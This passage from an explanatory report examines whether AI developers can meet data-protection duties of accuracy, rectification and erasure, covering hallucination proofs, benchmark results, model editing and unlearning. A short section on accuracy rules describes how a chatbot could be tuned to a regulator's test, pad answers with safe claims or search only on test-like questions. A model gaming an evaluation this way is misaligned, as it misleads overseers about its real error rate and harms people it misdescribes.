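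The FTC has since applied the same remedy to other companies. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from a face recognition system that had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, along with any algorithms developed from those images.

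These orders show that a developer can always remove a person's data from its products by deleting every model trained on that data. This takes no new technology, but the developer has to pay for a replacement and loses sales until it is ready.

The companies in these cases lost little by destroying their models. Everalbum had closed its photo app in 2020, and said that its latest face recognition model did not use the app's photographs. Rite Aid had stopped using its system three years before the order. Neither company was in a position like OpenAI's, and none of these orders concerned a large language model. Destroying a model that cost $100 million to train would be an extreme response to one person's request, but less extreme if the developer had unlawfully collected data from millions of people.

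Developers also retire models for their own reasons. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it had better ones, and the Canadian federal commissioner counted this as ending the company's excessive use of personal information in those models. A regulator could use this cycle by letting a developer keep an existing model for a limited time if the next one leaves out the data. The regulator would still have to check that the developer did not train the new model on the old one's answers, which could carry over some of the same information, and a sworn statement would be weak evidence that it had not.

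### Whether weak enforcement explains the results

OpenAI mostly responded to regulators by building notices, forms, settings and blocklists, which engineers already knew how to make. The masking tool and the more precise filter are better evidence that pressure can lead to new techniques, but neither changes what a finished model has learned.

A developer had little reason to fear a penalty for failing to correct or erase what its language model had learned. noyb calculates that only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities end in a fine. Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, has ignored fines of about €100 million from four European authorities, which have found no way to collect them. A week before the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.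 In the investment formula, a 1.3% chance of a $500 million fine would justify only $6.5 million of research. The chance is surely higher for a company as prominent as OpenAI, but nobody has yet had to pay for this kind of failure. The Garante's newer fines against chatbot companies do not change this. In July 2026, for example, the news agency Radiocor reported a fine of €158,000 against the operator of Character.AI over notices, late paperwork and age checks.

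OpenAI was also slow to do things that were technically easy. From April 2023, users could change their account settings to stop it from training on their conversations, but only by giving up their chat history. OpenAI took a year to separate the two settings, and the Canadian investigators called the original design deceptive. People using ChatGPT in a phone's web browser without an account did not reliably get the option to refuse training until November 2025. Yet OpenAI met most of the Garante's demands in 17 days when the regulator had shut ChatGPT out of Italy, so lack of urgency explains at least some of the delays.

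No regulator has set a deadline for developing a method to correct or erase what a model has learned, so it is harder to say whether urgency would have produced one. Carmakers in 1970 were given an emissions limit in grams per mile and a model year by which to meet it, while OpenAI has received requests that it could satisfy with a filter. The request in Holmen's case, to fine-tune the model until it stops producing inaccurate results, comes closest to a technology-forcing demand, but the Irish authority has not ruled on it.

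The difference between accuracy and erasure suggests that incentives matter. Customers want true answers, and OpenAI has made its models more accurate without any regulator setting a target. In OpenAI's tests on short biographies of notable people, its 2025 model GPT-5-Thinking got 3.7% of facts wrong without web search and 1.0% with it. Customers gain nothing when a developer erases a stranger's data, and for erasure OpenAI still relies on blocking and on leaving the data out of the next model. But erasure may simply be the harder problem, in which case a bigger fine would not have led OpenAI to solve it by now.

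## Whether models can be made to stop stating falsehoods

OpenAI's models have become more accurate, but they still sometimes make false statements about people. Some researchers argue that every language model always will. If they are right, no fine or deadline could make developers comply with a law against false statements. The argument rests mainly on two proofs, but neither shows that a chatbot that can decline to answer must state falsehoods about real people.

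### A proof that every model fails somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure for turning questions into answers that a computer can always finish. They assume each question has exactly one correct answer and count a model as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong.

The proof uses diagonalization, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century. It starts with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each question, and the model's answer in each cell. One can then write an answer key that contradicts model 1 on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on down the diagonal.

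| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 answers | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 answers | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 answers | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Answer key | No | Yes | No |

Every model on the list gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. With a slightly more complex answer key, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

The proof works by choosing the correct answers after looking at the models' answers, but Max Schrems's date of birth does not depend on what any chatbot says. The theorem shows that for every model there is some possible set of truths that it would get wrong, but not that the actual facts about people form such a set. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. Their reply is more convincing for some of their other examples, such as logic problems that no computer can solve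 in a reasonable time, than for birthdays.

Infinitely many errors can also be harmless. A model that fails only on questions longer than a million words could make infinitely many errors without affecting anyone, because nobody asks questions that long. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but prove that suitable algorithms and enough good training data can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. Enough good data is hard to get for a private person whom the training text mentions once or not at all.

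Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Their theorem still applies to a model that declines only some questions, because once it answers questions outside its training data, someone can write an answer key that contradicts it. But that key again depends on the model's answers and need not match the real facts. Xu and colleagues also say the theorem does not apply to a model that consults outside knowledge, as ChatGPT does when it searches the web. Some later papers are less careful. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls hallucination an inevitable feature of any learning system that works across open-ended domains. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) describes asking a model for a sentence it cannot generate, and counts silence or refusal as a failure too. That may be a fair way to judge a product, but a chatbot that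 stays silent has said nothing false about anyone.

### Facts that appear only once

The other proof is closer to Schrems's problem. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study calibrated models, whose probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate predictions of text.

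Suppose that a model trains on 1,000 documents, each stating one fact, and that 200 of those facts appear only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing then estimates that about 20% of any further documents would state facts that the first 1,000 did not contain. A calibrated model reproduces this pattern, so about 20% of its own statements will also be new. But if the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays or what somebody had for lunch, nothing in the training text shows which new statements are true. False ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all the new statements will be false. In outline:

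hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen only once − miscalibration − small corrections

The proof assumes training text with no errors, at most one fact per document, and a model that generates text without being asked a question. Kalai and Vempala chose these conditions because they are simple and favorable, so real models could do worse. The proof also defines truth oddly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" is whatever the source of the training text contains. If a model trained on Wikipedia states something true that Wikipedia lacks, that statement counts as a hallucination.

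The miscalibration term allows a model to hallucinate less if it is badly calibrated. A model that answers "I don't know" instead of inventing a date is more truthful, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because people rarely write that in ordinary documents. Kalai and Vempala therefore warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound covers the pre-trained model, and developers already give up some calibration during fine-tuning to reduce false statements. They also find no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong if they appear many times in its training text. A model should therefore get Einstein's birthday right, but it is more likely to invent a birthday for someone mentioned only in an obituary.

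### Why models guess

Kalai and Vempala extended this work with two colleagues. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect generating statements with the apparently easier task of judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, and the model must sort them. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

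share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − miscalibration

A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so the middle term is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least 19% of the birthday statements it generates will be false. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones at all misclassifies half of them, and nearly every birthday statement it generates is false.

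Like the earlier bound, this one applies only to calibrated models, including those that sometimes answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have only been pre-trained. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it combines a database of fixed questions and answers with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company would have trouble arguing that false statements are unavoidable in principle. Its claim that accuracy is still a matter for research is easier to defend, because customers would not accept that database as a substitute for ChatGPT.

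Fine-tuning could teach models to decline to answer when they don't know, but they often guess anyway. In May 2025, the researcher Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and his colleagues blame such guessing on the tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

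They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

| Probability of being right | Expected score under ordinary marking | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Best choice at t = 0.75 |
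|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

The threshold t can depend on the harm. For an accusation of murder, like the one ChatGPT made against Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a regulator might set t at 0.99, so that a false statement loses 99 points. An outsider could check whether a model follows such instructions by varying t and seeing whether its error rate changes as it should.

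All of this depends on the model's confidence reliably indicating whether it is right. The evidence is fairly encouraging. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, though less so after fine-tuning, and other researchers have found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is true. Kalai and colleagues argue that better scoring would reduce guessing, but they did not train a model under the new scoring to test this.

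### How often current models are wrong

Some tests now penalize wrong answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched one in November 2025, with hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. During 2026 the top score rose to 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and then to 44 (GPT-6 Astra).

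Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave roughly 9% unanswered or partly answered. When it does not give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does so only 4% of the time, so it is wrong on at most 4% of all the questions. A model does not need to be powerful to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, ranks third at 8%. A model that recalls little can still avoid falsehoods by often declining to answer.

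Developers can evidently move a model along this scale. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on an earlier pair of Anthropic models, notes that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for recalling facts but 15th for avoiding false answers. A rule on accuracy would change whether a developer cares more about recalling facts or avoiding false answers.

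There is less evidence on questions about people. In OpenAI's 2025 tests on biographies of notable people, without web search, the error rates of seven of its models ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. Monperrus (2026), a researcher in Sweden, asked 29 models about his own life, which let him spot errors that an outsider would miss. Several models made no false statements about him, including the GPT-5 family, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is good evidence that a model can describe a real person without inventing anything, but he is only one person, and there is more information online about an academic than about most people.

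The error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or answers. Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.2, 0.8% of claims were false, but 5.8% of answers contained at least one major error. Both figures can be right, because a long answer contains many claims. The rate per answer matters because one false claim, such as calling someone a criminal, can harm that person even if the rest of the answer is accurate.

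### Asking the same thing sixteen times

Most tests count how often a model is right on a single try. But many people may ask a chatbot about the same person, and the answers can differ. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that 100 people all get a true answer is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and the models had no search or other tools. The top five models got 96 to 98% of questions right on a single try. On average, they would get all four variants right four times in a row, or 16 correct answers in all, for only 85.8% of the groups.

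Small differences between models on a single try became large when all sixteen answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, trailed the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on one try and by 29.4 points across all sixteen.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the stricter measure. If its errors had been spread at random, the stricter score would have been about 70%, so they must be concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. A developer could detect many of the unstable errors by running the model several times and having it decline to answer if the answers differ. That would have exposed DeepSeek's three birthdays. But it takes several times as much computing and doesn't catch errors the model repeats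 every time.

These results are weak evidence of how often models are wrong about people. Kelly and colleagues picked questions that at least one model had already failed, and misreading a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers. Their test also gives no credit for declining to answer, which is reasonable for a question about mugs but would encourage models to guess birthdays.

Most of the models became more consistent when given more computing time to reason, especially on mathematics and other text puzzles, but the extra time may not help with facts. CodingFleet, a website that compared two hallucination tests in 2026, found that reasoning modes produced two to three times as many false statements. Both findings can be true because a model can work out a sum by reasoning longer, but not a fact such as a stranger's date of birth.

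### What search adds

Search gives the model text to answer from, so the model relies less on what its weights have retained. In OpenAI's biography tests, search removed almost three-quarters of GPT-5-Thinking's errors. Kalai and Vempala's work helps to explain why. A database can store a fact that appears only once as reliably as one that appears a thousand times, so search can help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

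A search takes time, and the model has to process the results. If it reads five 2,000-token pages to answer a 20-token question, it processes about 500 times as much text as the question alone. Checking the draft answer against those pages takes more computation. This is practical for a question about a named person, which may be where it is most needed to comply with the law, but a developer would not want to do it for every sentence a chatbot writes.

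Several kinds of error remain:

- **The model misreports its source.** CodingFleet cites a test by the company Vectara in which models summarize a text they have in front of them. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 had one of 12.0%.
- **The source is wrong, or describes someone else.** A chatbot can faithfully repeat a false newspaper story, or give one John Smith the convictions of another.
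- **There is no source.** Most people's birthdays are not on any public web page. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

Errors of the first kind are the easiest to reduce. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why they must occur, because software can compare the answer with the source and remove whatever the source does not support. Monperrus tested language models as checkers of statements about himself, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines the share of false statements that a checker catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A checker that caught 93% of errors would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.7%. It would probably do worse on statements about people for whom nobody had already marked the errors.

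Checking a model's answer against a source cannot correct an error in the source itself. Consulting several independent sources would help, but there may be only one source about a private person, and then the safe response is for the model to decline to answer.

### An accuracy rule that developers could meet

The GDPR's accuracy principle does not set a maximum error rate. If a regulator wanted to set one for statements about people, the error rate developers could achieve would depend mostly on how often the chatbot was allowed to decline to answer.

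| Rule | Could a developer of a general chatbot meet it now? |
|---|---|
| Answer every question and never state a falsehood | No. Some answers are in no source that the chatbot could consult, so it would have to guess. |
| Never state a falsehood, but decline when unsure | Not while remaining a general chatbot. No proof rules it out for the actual facts about people, but only narrow systems, such as a fixed database, are known to manage it. |
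| State a falsehood in at most 5% of answers, and decline when unsure | Very likely, if it may decline as often as it likes. |
| The same, and also answer most questions that reliable public sources settle | Probably for well-known people, using search. For private individuals there is too little evidence to say. |

The 5% limit is an example. Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that developers could meet a strict limit even on hard questions, and they could meet a stricter one by raising the confidence that the model needs before it answers. So a developer who said that no such limit is feasible would in effect be saying that meeting it would make the product less useful. That may be true, and the last rule in the table addresses it by also setting a minimum for usefulness. A regulator could raise that minimum over time to push developers beyond what they can do today.

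Without that minimum, a developer could comply by refusing to discuss anyone. It could also exploit the way the regulator counts falsehoods. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions about private people, declines 990 and answers ten, three of them falsely. Calculated over all questions, its error rate is 0.3%, but calculated over answers, it is 30%. If the regulator counts individual claims instead, the developer can lower the rate by padding answers, for example by adding twenty safe remarks about someone's profession to one false remark about a conviction. Vague answers are harder to police. A chatbot could say that someone was "born in the second half of the 20th century", which is true of most living adults but would help almost no one who asks.

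A developer could also tune its model to the test, as Volkswagen did with its cars, or run expensive searches only for questions that look like the regulator's. Keeping the questions secret helps against tuning. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, the average scores on the two sets differed by 0.2 points, so developers do not seem to have trained their models on the published questions. They might do so if a fine depended on the result. To counter selective searching, the regulator would need to draw its questions from real conversations, with users' details removed, so that developers could not tell them from ordinary ones.

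Checking answers about private individuals also requires someone who knows the facts. Monperrus's method would work on a larger scale if a regulator recruited volunteers to mark what a chatbot says about them. If the chatbot gives 300 answers about randomly chosen volunteers and none are false, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the chatbot's error rate is below 1%. The regulator should count refusals separately and continue until it has 300 answers, which could take a long time if the chatbot declines nearly every question.

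## Whether one false statement about a person can be corrected

Suppose a chatbot says that Hanna Verbeek, an invented piano teacher from Ghent, was born on 9 August 1968. She was born on 4 May 1971, and she asks the developer to correct the error. Even if the chatbot's overall error rate is low, her request succeeds only if the chatbot gives either the right date or no date, however people ask for it.

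The developer could first ask the chatbot for the person's date of birth twenty times in different words. If the dates vary, the model is guessing. If the chatbot always gives 9 August 1968, the date probably comes from its training text or from a web page it reads before answering. The developer can then make the correction in any of four places.

| Place | What the developer changes | Effect on answers | What stays the same |
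|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text for the next model | None until that model replaces this one | The present model |
| Weights | Some of the present model's numbers | The right date, if the edit works | Copies of the model that others hold |
| Retrieved material | What the model reads before answering | The right date, if the model uses it | All the weights |
| Output | The finished answer | Usually no date at all | All the weights |

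Correcting the training data does not fix a date that the model made up, and adding the true date may not help if it appears only once. Public training datasets also still contain errors that the publishers had formally corrected, according to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), which examined EU laws, internet standards and retracted scientific papers. A private person, such as a piano teacher, has no official journal in which to publish a correction to their date of birth.

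*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that the right to rectification presumes someone can trace an error to a specific item, which is rarely possible with generated text. This is largely true of the weights, which contain no record for Verbeek. Tracing the error is less of an obstacle elsewhere in the system, because her request already identifies the question and the wrong answer.

### How ROME changes a fact

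ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a well-known method of model editing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) tested it mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and updates that list in a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention copies information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. To find out where a fact comes from, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

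1. They ran it normally, and it answered "Seattle".
2. They added random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They added the noise again but restored a single hidden state to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" came back, that state mattered.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests pointed to the MLPs in the middle layers, which seem to retrieve what the model has learned about a person when it reaches the end of their name.

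ROME treats one weight matrix W in such an MLP as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the name, and the product Wk, the value, represents what the model retrieves. To edit Verbeek's birthday, the developer first computes her key k\* by running her name through the model after 50 short random texts and averaging the results. An optimizer then searches for a value v\* that makes the model complete "Hanna Verbeek was born on" with the right date, while barely changing how it completes "Hanna Verbeek is a". Finally, the developer replaces W with:

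Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the model retrieves the new date. The change is "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

For any other key k, the retrieved value shifts by Λ × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small if k is very different from k\*. For simplicity, we can leave out C and suppose that Verbeek's key is (1, 0) and that the edit shifts her value by 3. The value for a name with the key (0, 1) then doesn't shift, but the value for a name with the key (0.8, 0.6) shifts by 2.4. ROME computes the key from the name, so another Hanna Verbeek would have almost the same key, and the edit would probably give her the piano teacher's birthday too.

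Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They used false facts so that the model could not already know them. Their editing method, ROME, succeeded in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with new wording. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the right answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4% of cases after editing, compared with 78.1% before.

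This definition of success is too lenient for Verbeek. If the edited model assigns the right date a probability of 2% and the old date 1%, the edit counts as a success, even though the model will nearly always output something else. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, and did not intend it for large-scale use.

### Edited models under ordinary questioning

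Later editing methods also had reported success rates of around 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions the models had previously got wrong, and let the models answer as they would for a user. The average success rate on one model was 38.5%.

Most of the difference came from two features of the older tests. They fed the model the correct answer as it went along, so a model that had to generate "4 May 1971" was given "4 May" before it reached the year. They also cut off the answer at the length of the correct one, which hid any later mistakes. One edited model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added "ends at noon on April 2nd".

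When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, as a developer with many complainants might, the average success rate fell to about 10%. ROME's rate was about 0.1%, while the best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%.

An edit can also work for one form of a question and fail for another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". With MEMIT, a successor to ROME, this kind of mistake occurred in 69% of cases on one set of facts but only 6% on another, so the problem is less general than the paper's title implies. The methods also did badly on true-or-false questions. One edited model produced the new fact 93% of the time when asked directly, but judged a statement of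 that fact correctly only 37% of the time. Verbeek's edited chatbot might give the right date and then deny it when a user asks for confirmation.

### Implied facts and side effects

If Verbeek was born in May 1971, she is 55 in December 2026, and a correction that leaves the chatbot giving her age as 58 is incomplete. Researchers long found that edits rarely carried over to such implied facts, but newer models do better because they can reason from the edited fact. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked edited models two-step questions in an ordinary chat. Qwen3.5-9B, edited with ROME, scored 65.8 out of 100 for accuracy, with full marks on 57% of the questions and none on 24%.

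The same edits often affected other facts about the same subject. On a different question about that subject, the ROME-edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the right one in 67% of cases, compared with 6% before editing. For example, if asked when Verbeek opened her music school, the model might give 4 May 1971 a higher probability than the right date.

Edits can damage unrelated abilities as well. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that a reasoning model's accuracy in mathematics fell to almost zero after 100 ROME edits. They suggest that even a small edit can be large compared with the weakest signals inside a model:

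relative change = shift caused by the edit ÷ usual size of the signal

A shift of 0.01 changes a signal of size 1 by 1%, but it is ten times as large as a signal of size 0.001. Ren and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They also noticed that reasoning models sometimes returned to the outdated fact while working through a question, even after an edit had changed their immediate answer.

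Some newer methods still work after far more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied editors that still work after 20,000 edits and found that they all continually rescale their updates using statistics from earlier updates. Performance collapsed without this rescaling.

The best result on scale comes from Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes much of the team behind the pessimistic 2025 evaluation. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, they noticed that earlier researchers had trained a model on each fact until the model memorized it, then moved to the next, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues instead passed repeatedly through the whole set of facts and adjusted only a small part of the model. After 100,000 edits, a model with 72 billion weights answered 99.8% of the edited questions correctly, and its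 average score on general tests fell only from 64.8 to 62.5.

Its success rate on reworded questions, however, was 57.6%. Verbeek could ask the developer's test question and see the right date, while many users who worded the question differently still got a wrong one. Training on several wordings of each fact would probably help. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports 80% success on reworded questions, with a much smaller model and far fewer edits. But the edited model answered only 18% of multi-step questions correctly, and its score for preserving unrelated facts was 38%.

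Even a successful edit may leave the old fact in the model. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered the original answer for about 80% of edited facts by changing only the model's input. That matters less for rectification than for erasure, since an ordinary user who asks for a birthday will not try to recover the old one. But it means a later change to the system could bring the error back, so the developer should retest old corrections after every update.

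### A record the chatbot consults

A developer can leave the weights alone and keep a register of verified corrections. Verbeek's entry would contain her name, a few details that distinguish her from other people, and the corrected fact. A question about her would go through these steps:

1. Software detects her name in the question or in the draft answer.
2. It compares the conversation with the entries under that name.
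3. If one matches, it adds the correction to the text that the model reads.
4. A separate program checks the finished answer for a conflicting birth date, and corrects or removes it.

The closest published evidence concerns the third step. Ren and colleagues compared editing methods with SCR, a simple system that finds relevant facts in a separate store and shows them to the model. SCR beat every method that changed the model's weights. The table compares SCR with the strongest editing methods after long runs of edits. The models and questions differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

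| Method and model | Edited question | Reworded question | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 72 billion weights (Yang and colleagues) | 99.8% | 57.6% | Not measured |
| GLIME, 8 billion weights (Jung and colleagues) | 83% | 80% | 18% |
| AlphaEdit, 8 billion weights (Ren and colleagues) | 46% | 35% | 8% |
| SCR, same model as AlphaEdit (Ren and colleagues) | 90% | 90% | 45% |

SCR still failed on one question in ten, because a model's answer can contradict the text it is given. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) addresses this by also lowering the probability of the old answer while the model writes. The final check in Verbeek's case would be easier to build than a general fact-checker, since it only has to compare two dates. Lookups slow the chatbot down, but the software needs them only when a name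 in the register comes up.

Unlike a web search, the register would work for people whose details appear nowhere online, but the chatbot would then give a private person's true birthday to anyone who asked. Verbeek should be able to choose whether the chatbot shows the right date or says that it has no reliable date.

### Shared names, false requests and copies

If five women are named Hanna Verbeek and users ask about each equally often, a correction based on the name alone will be right for only one question in five. The register therefore has to match other details too, such as a town or an occupation. When the user supplies none, the chatbot can ask which Hanna Verbeek they mean or decline to give a date, which an edit to the weights does not allow.

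Some errors occur because a model confuses two people, for example by attributing one person's criminal conviction to the other. Deleting the conviction everywhere would make the model wrong about the person who was convicted. The entry should instead say that this Hanna Verbeek is not the one in the court case.

The developer also has to check who is asking. An identity card would prove Verbeek's date of birth, but it would also give the developer more sensitive data. The developer could delete the copy after checking it and keep only the result. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who disputes the accuracy of their data can demand that the controller restrict its use while checking it. The developer could stop the chatbot from giving any birth date for Verbeek as soon as she complains, and add the right one later.

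Most facts about a person are harder to verify than a birthday. A politician might claim that a true report of a fraud conviction is false, or someone might submit a false "correction" about a rival. The developer should ask for evidence, as the EU's highest court allows search engines to do, and leave well-documented facts in place. But it has an incentive to block facts without investigating, because blocking takes less work and few users will notice what is missing. A regulator could counter that incentive by checking a sample of accepted requests as well as rejected ones.

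A register helps only in products that check it. Like OpenAI's name filters, it could miss the version sold to software developers, unless the company ran the check on its own servers for every customer. The company cannot do that for a model that people have downloaded. It could send them an edit, since a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL consists of only about 8,000 numbers, but they would not have to install it. The edit might also fail on versions that users have modified, and a public list of corrections would reveal who had complained.

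### Which claim the evidence supports

When developers say that they cannot correct a false statement, they may mean that they cannot reliably rewrite the model's weights. The evidence mostly supports that claim. Researchers can make a model give a new answer to a particular question, even after 100,000 edits, but no method described here also reliably handles rewording, implied facts and people with similar names. This limit may not be permanent, and the 2025 fine-tuning result shows that poor technique can be mistaken for a limit. The tests used models that anyone can download, the largest with 72 billion weights. A developer that says editing works worse on its own model should publish its results.

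The evidence does not support the claim that a developer cannot stop its product from repeating a known error. OpenAI's newer filter already blocks single details about public figures. Extending it to private people would require identity checks, staff to review disputes and some extra computing, but no scientific discovery. No system will catch every wording, but a developer can withhold the date whenever it is unsure which person a user means.

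Whether correcting the product is legally enough depends partly on whether weights contain personal data, a question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagree. If they do, Verbeek could argue that the developer must correct the model as well as its answers. A regulator could check the answers without settling that question, by asking the product for her birthday in many different wordings, then for her age, and then about the other Hanna Verbeeks.

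## Whether one person's data can be removed from a trained model

Suppose Hanna Verbeek, the hypothetical piano teacher whose birthday the chatbot gets wrong, wants it to have no information about her at all. The developer searches its training text, finds a concert programme that mentions her and deletes the file. The chatbot's answers stay the same, because the model produces them from weights that were set during training months earlier.

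The developer cannot subtract the programme from the weights either. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that each adjustment in training starts from the weights that all the earlier ones produced. Once the programme has changed the weights, every later adjustment is slightly different too. Training also takes documents in random order, so two runs on the same text give different weights. Nobody has a practical way to calculate what one document contributed. A developer that had saved the weights just before training on the programme could go back to that copy, but would have to repeat all the training that followed.

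### Finding one person

Before removing Verbeek's data, the developer has to find them. A search for her name will miss a review that calls her "the boy's teacher" and will return pages about other women called Hanna Verbeek. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants their pictures removed from an image generator's training data. The developer must decide whether the request covers family photographs, or photographs with the person in the background. Laws on deletion tend to assume something like a customer account, where it is clear which data relate to the person, but developers do not sort web text by the people it mentions.

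Finding what the model itself has retained is harder. According to Grasshoff and colleagues, the most mature method for language models is a privacy audit, which often uses "canaries", random made-up facts that the developer puts into the training text to test later whether the model reveals them. An audit measures how much a model leaks in general, so it is little help in finding what the model retained about Verbeek. The results also depend on how the auditor designs the canaries and words the questions. Only someone who controls the training can plant canaries.

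A model may also produce facts about a person that were never in its training text. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who gives a model someone's address and age and gets a correct guess about that person's health, based on what the model learned from data about similar people. Deleting the person's records would not prevent this, because the guess does not depend on them.

### Exact unlearning and its cost

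Exact unlearning, as Bourtoule and colleagues define it, requires that training on a record and then unlearning it produce the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without it. The definition refers to probabilities because training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models.

Retraining the model from scratch without the record meets this definition automatically. If a training run costs $100 million and the developer retrains once a year for 10,000 requests, each request costs $10,000. Handling more requests per run lowers the cost of each but makes people wait longer.

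Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), reduces the amount of retraining:

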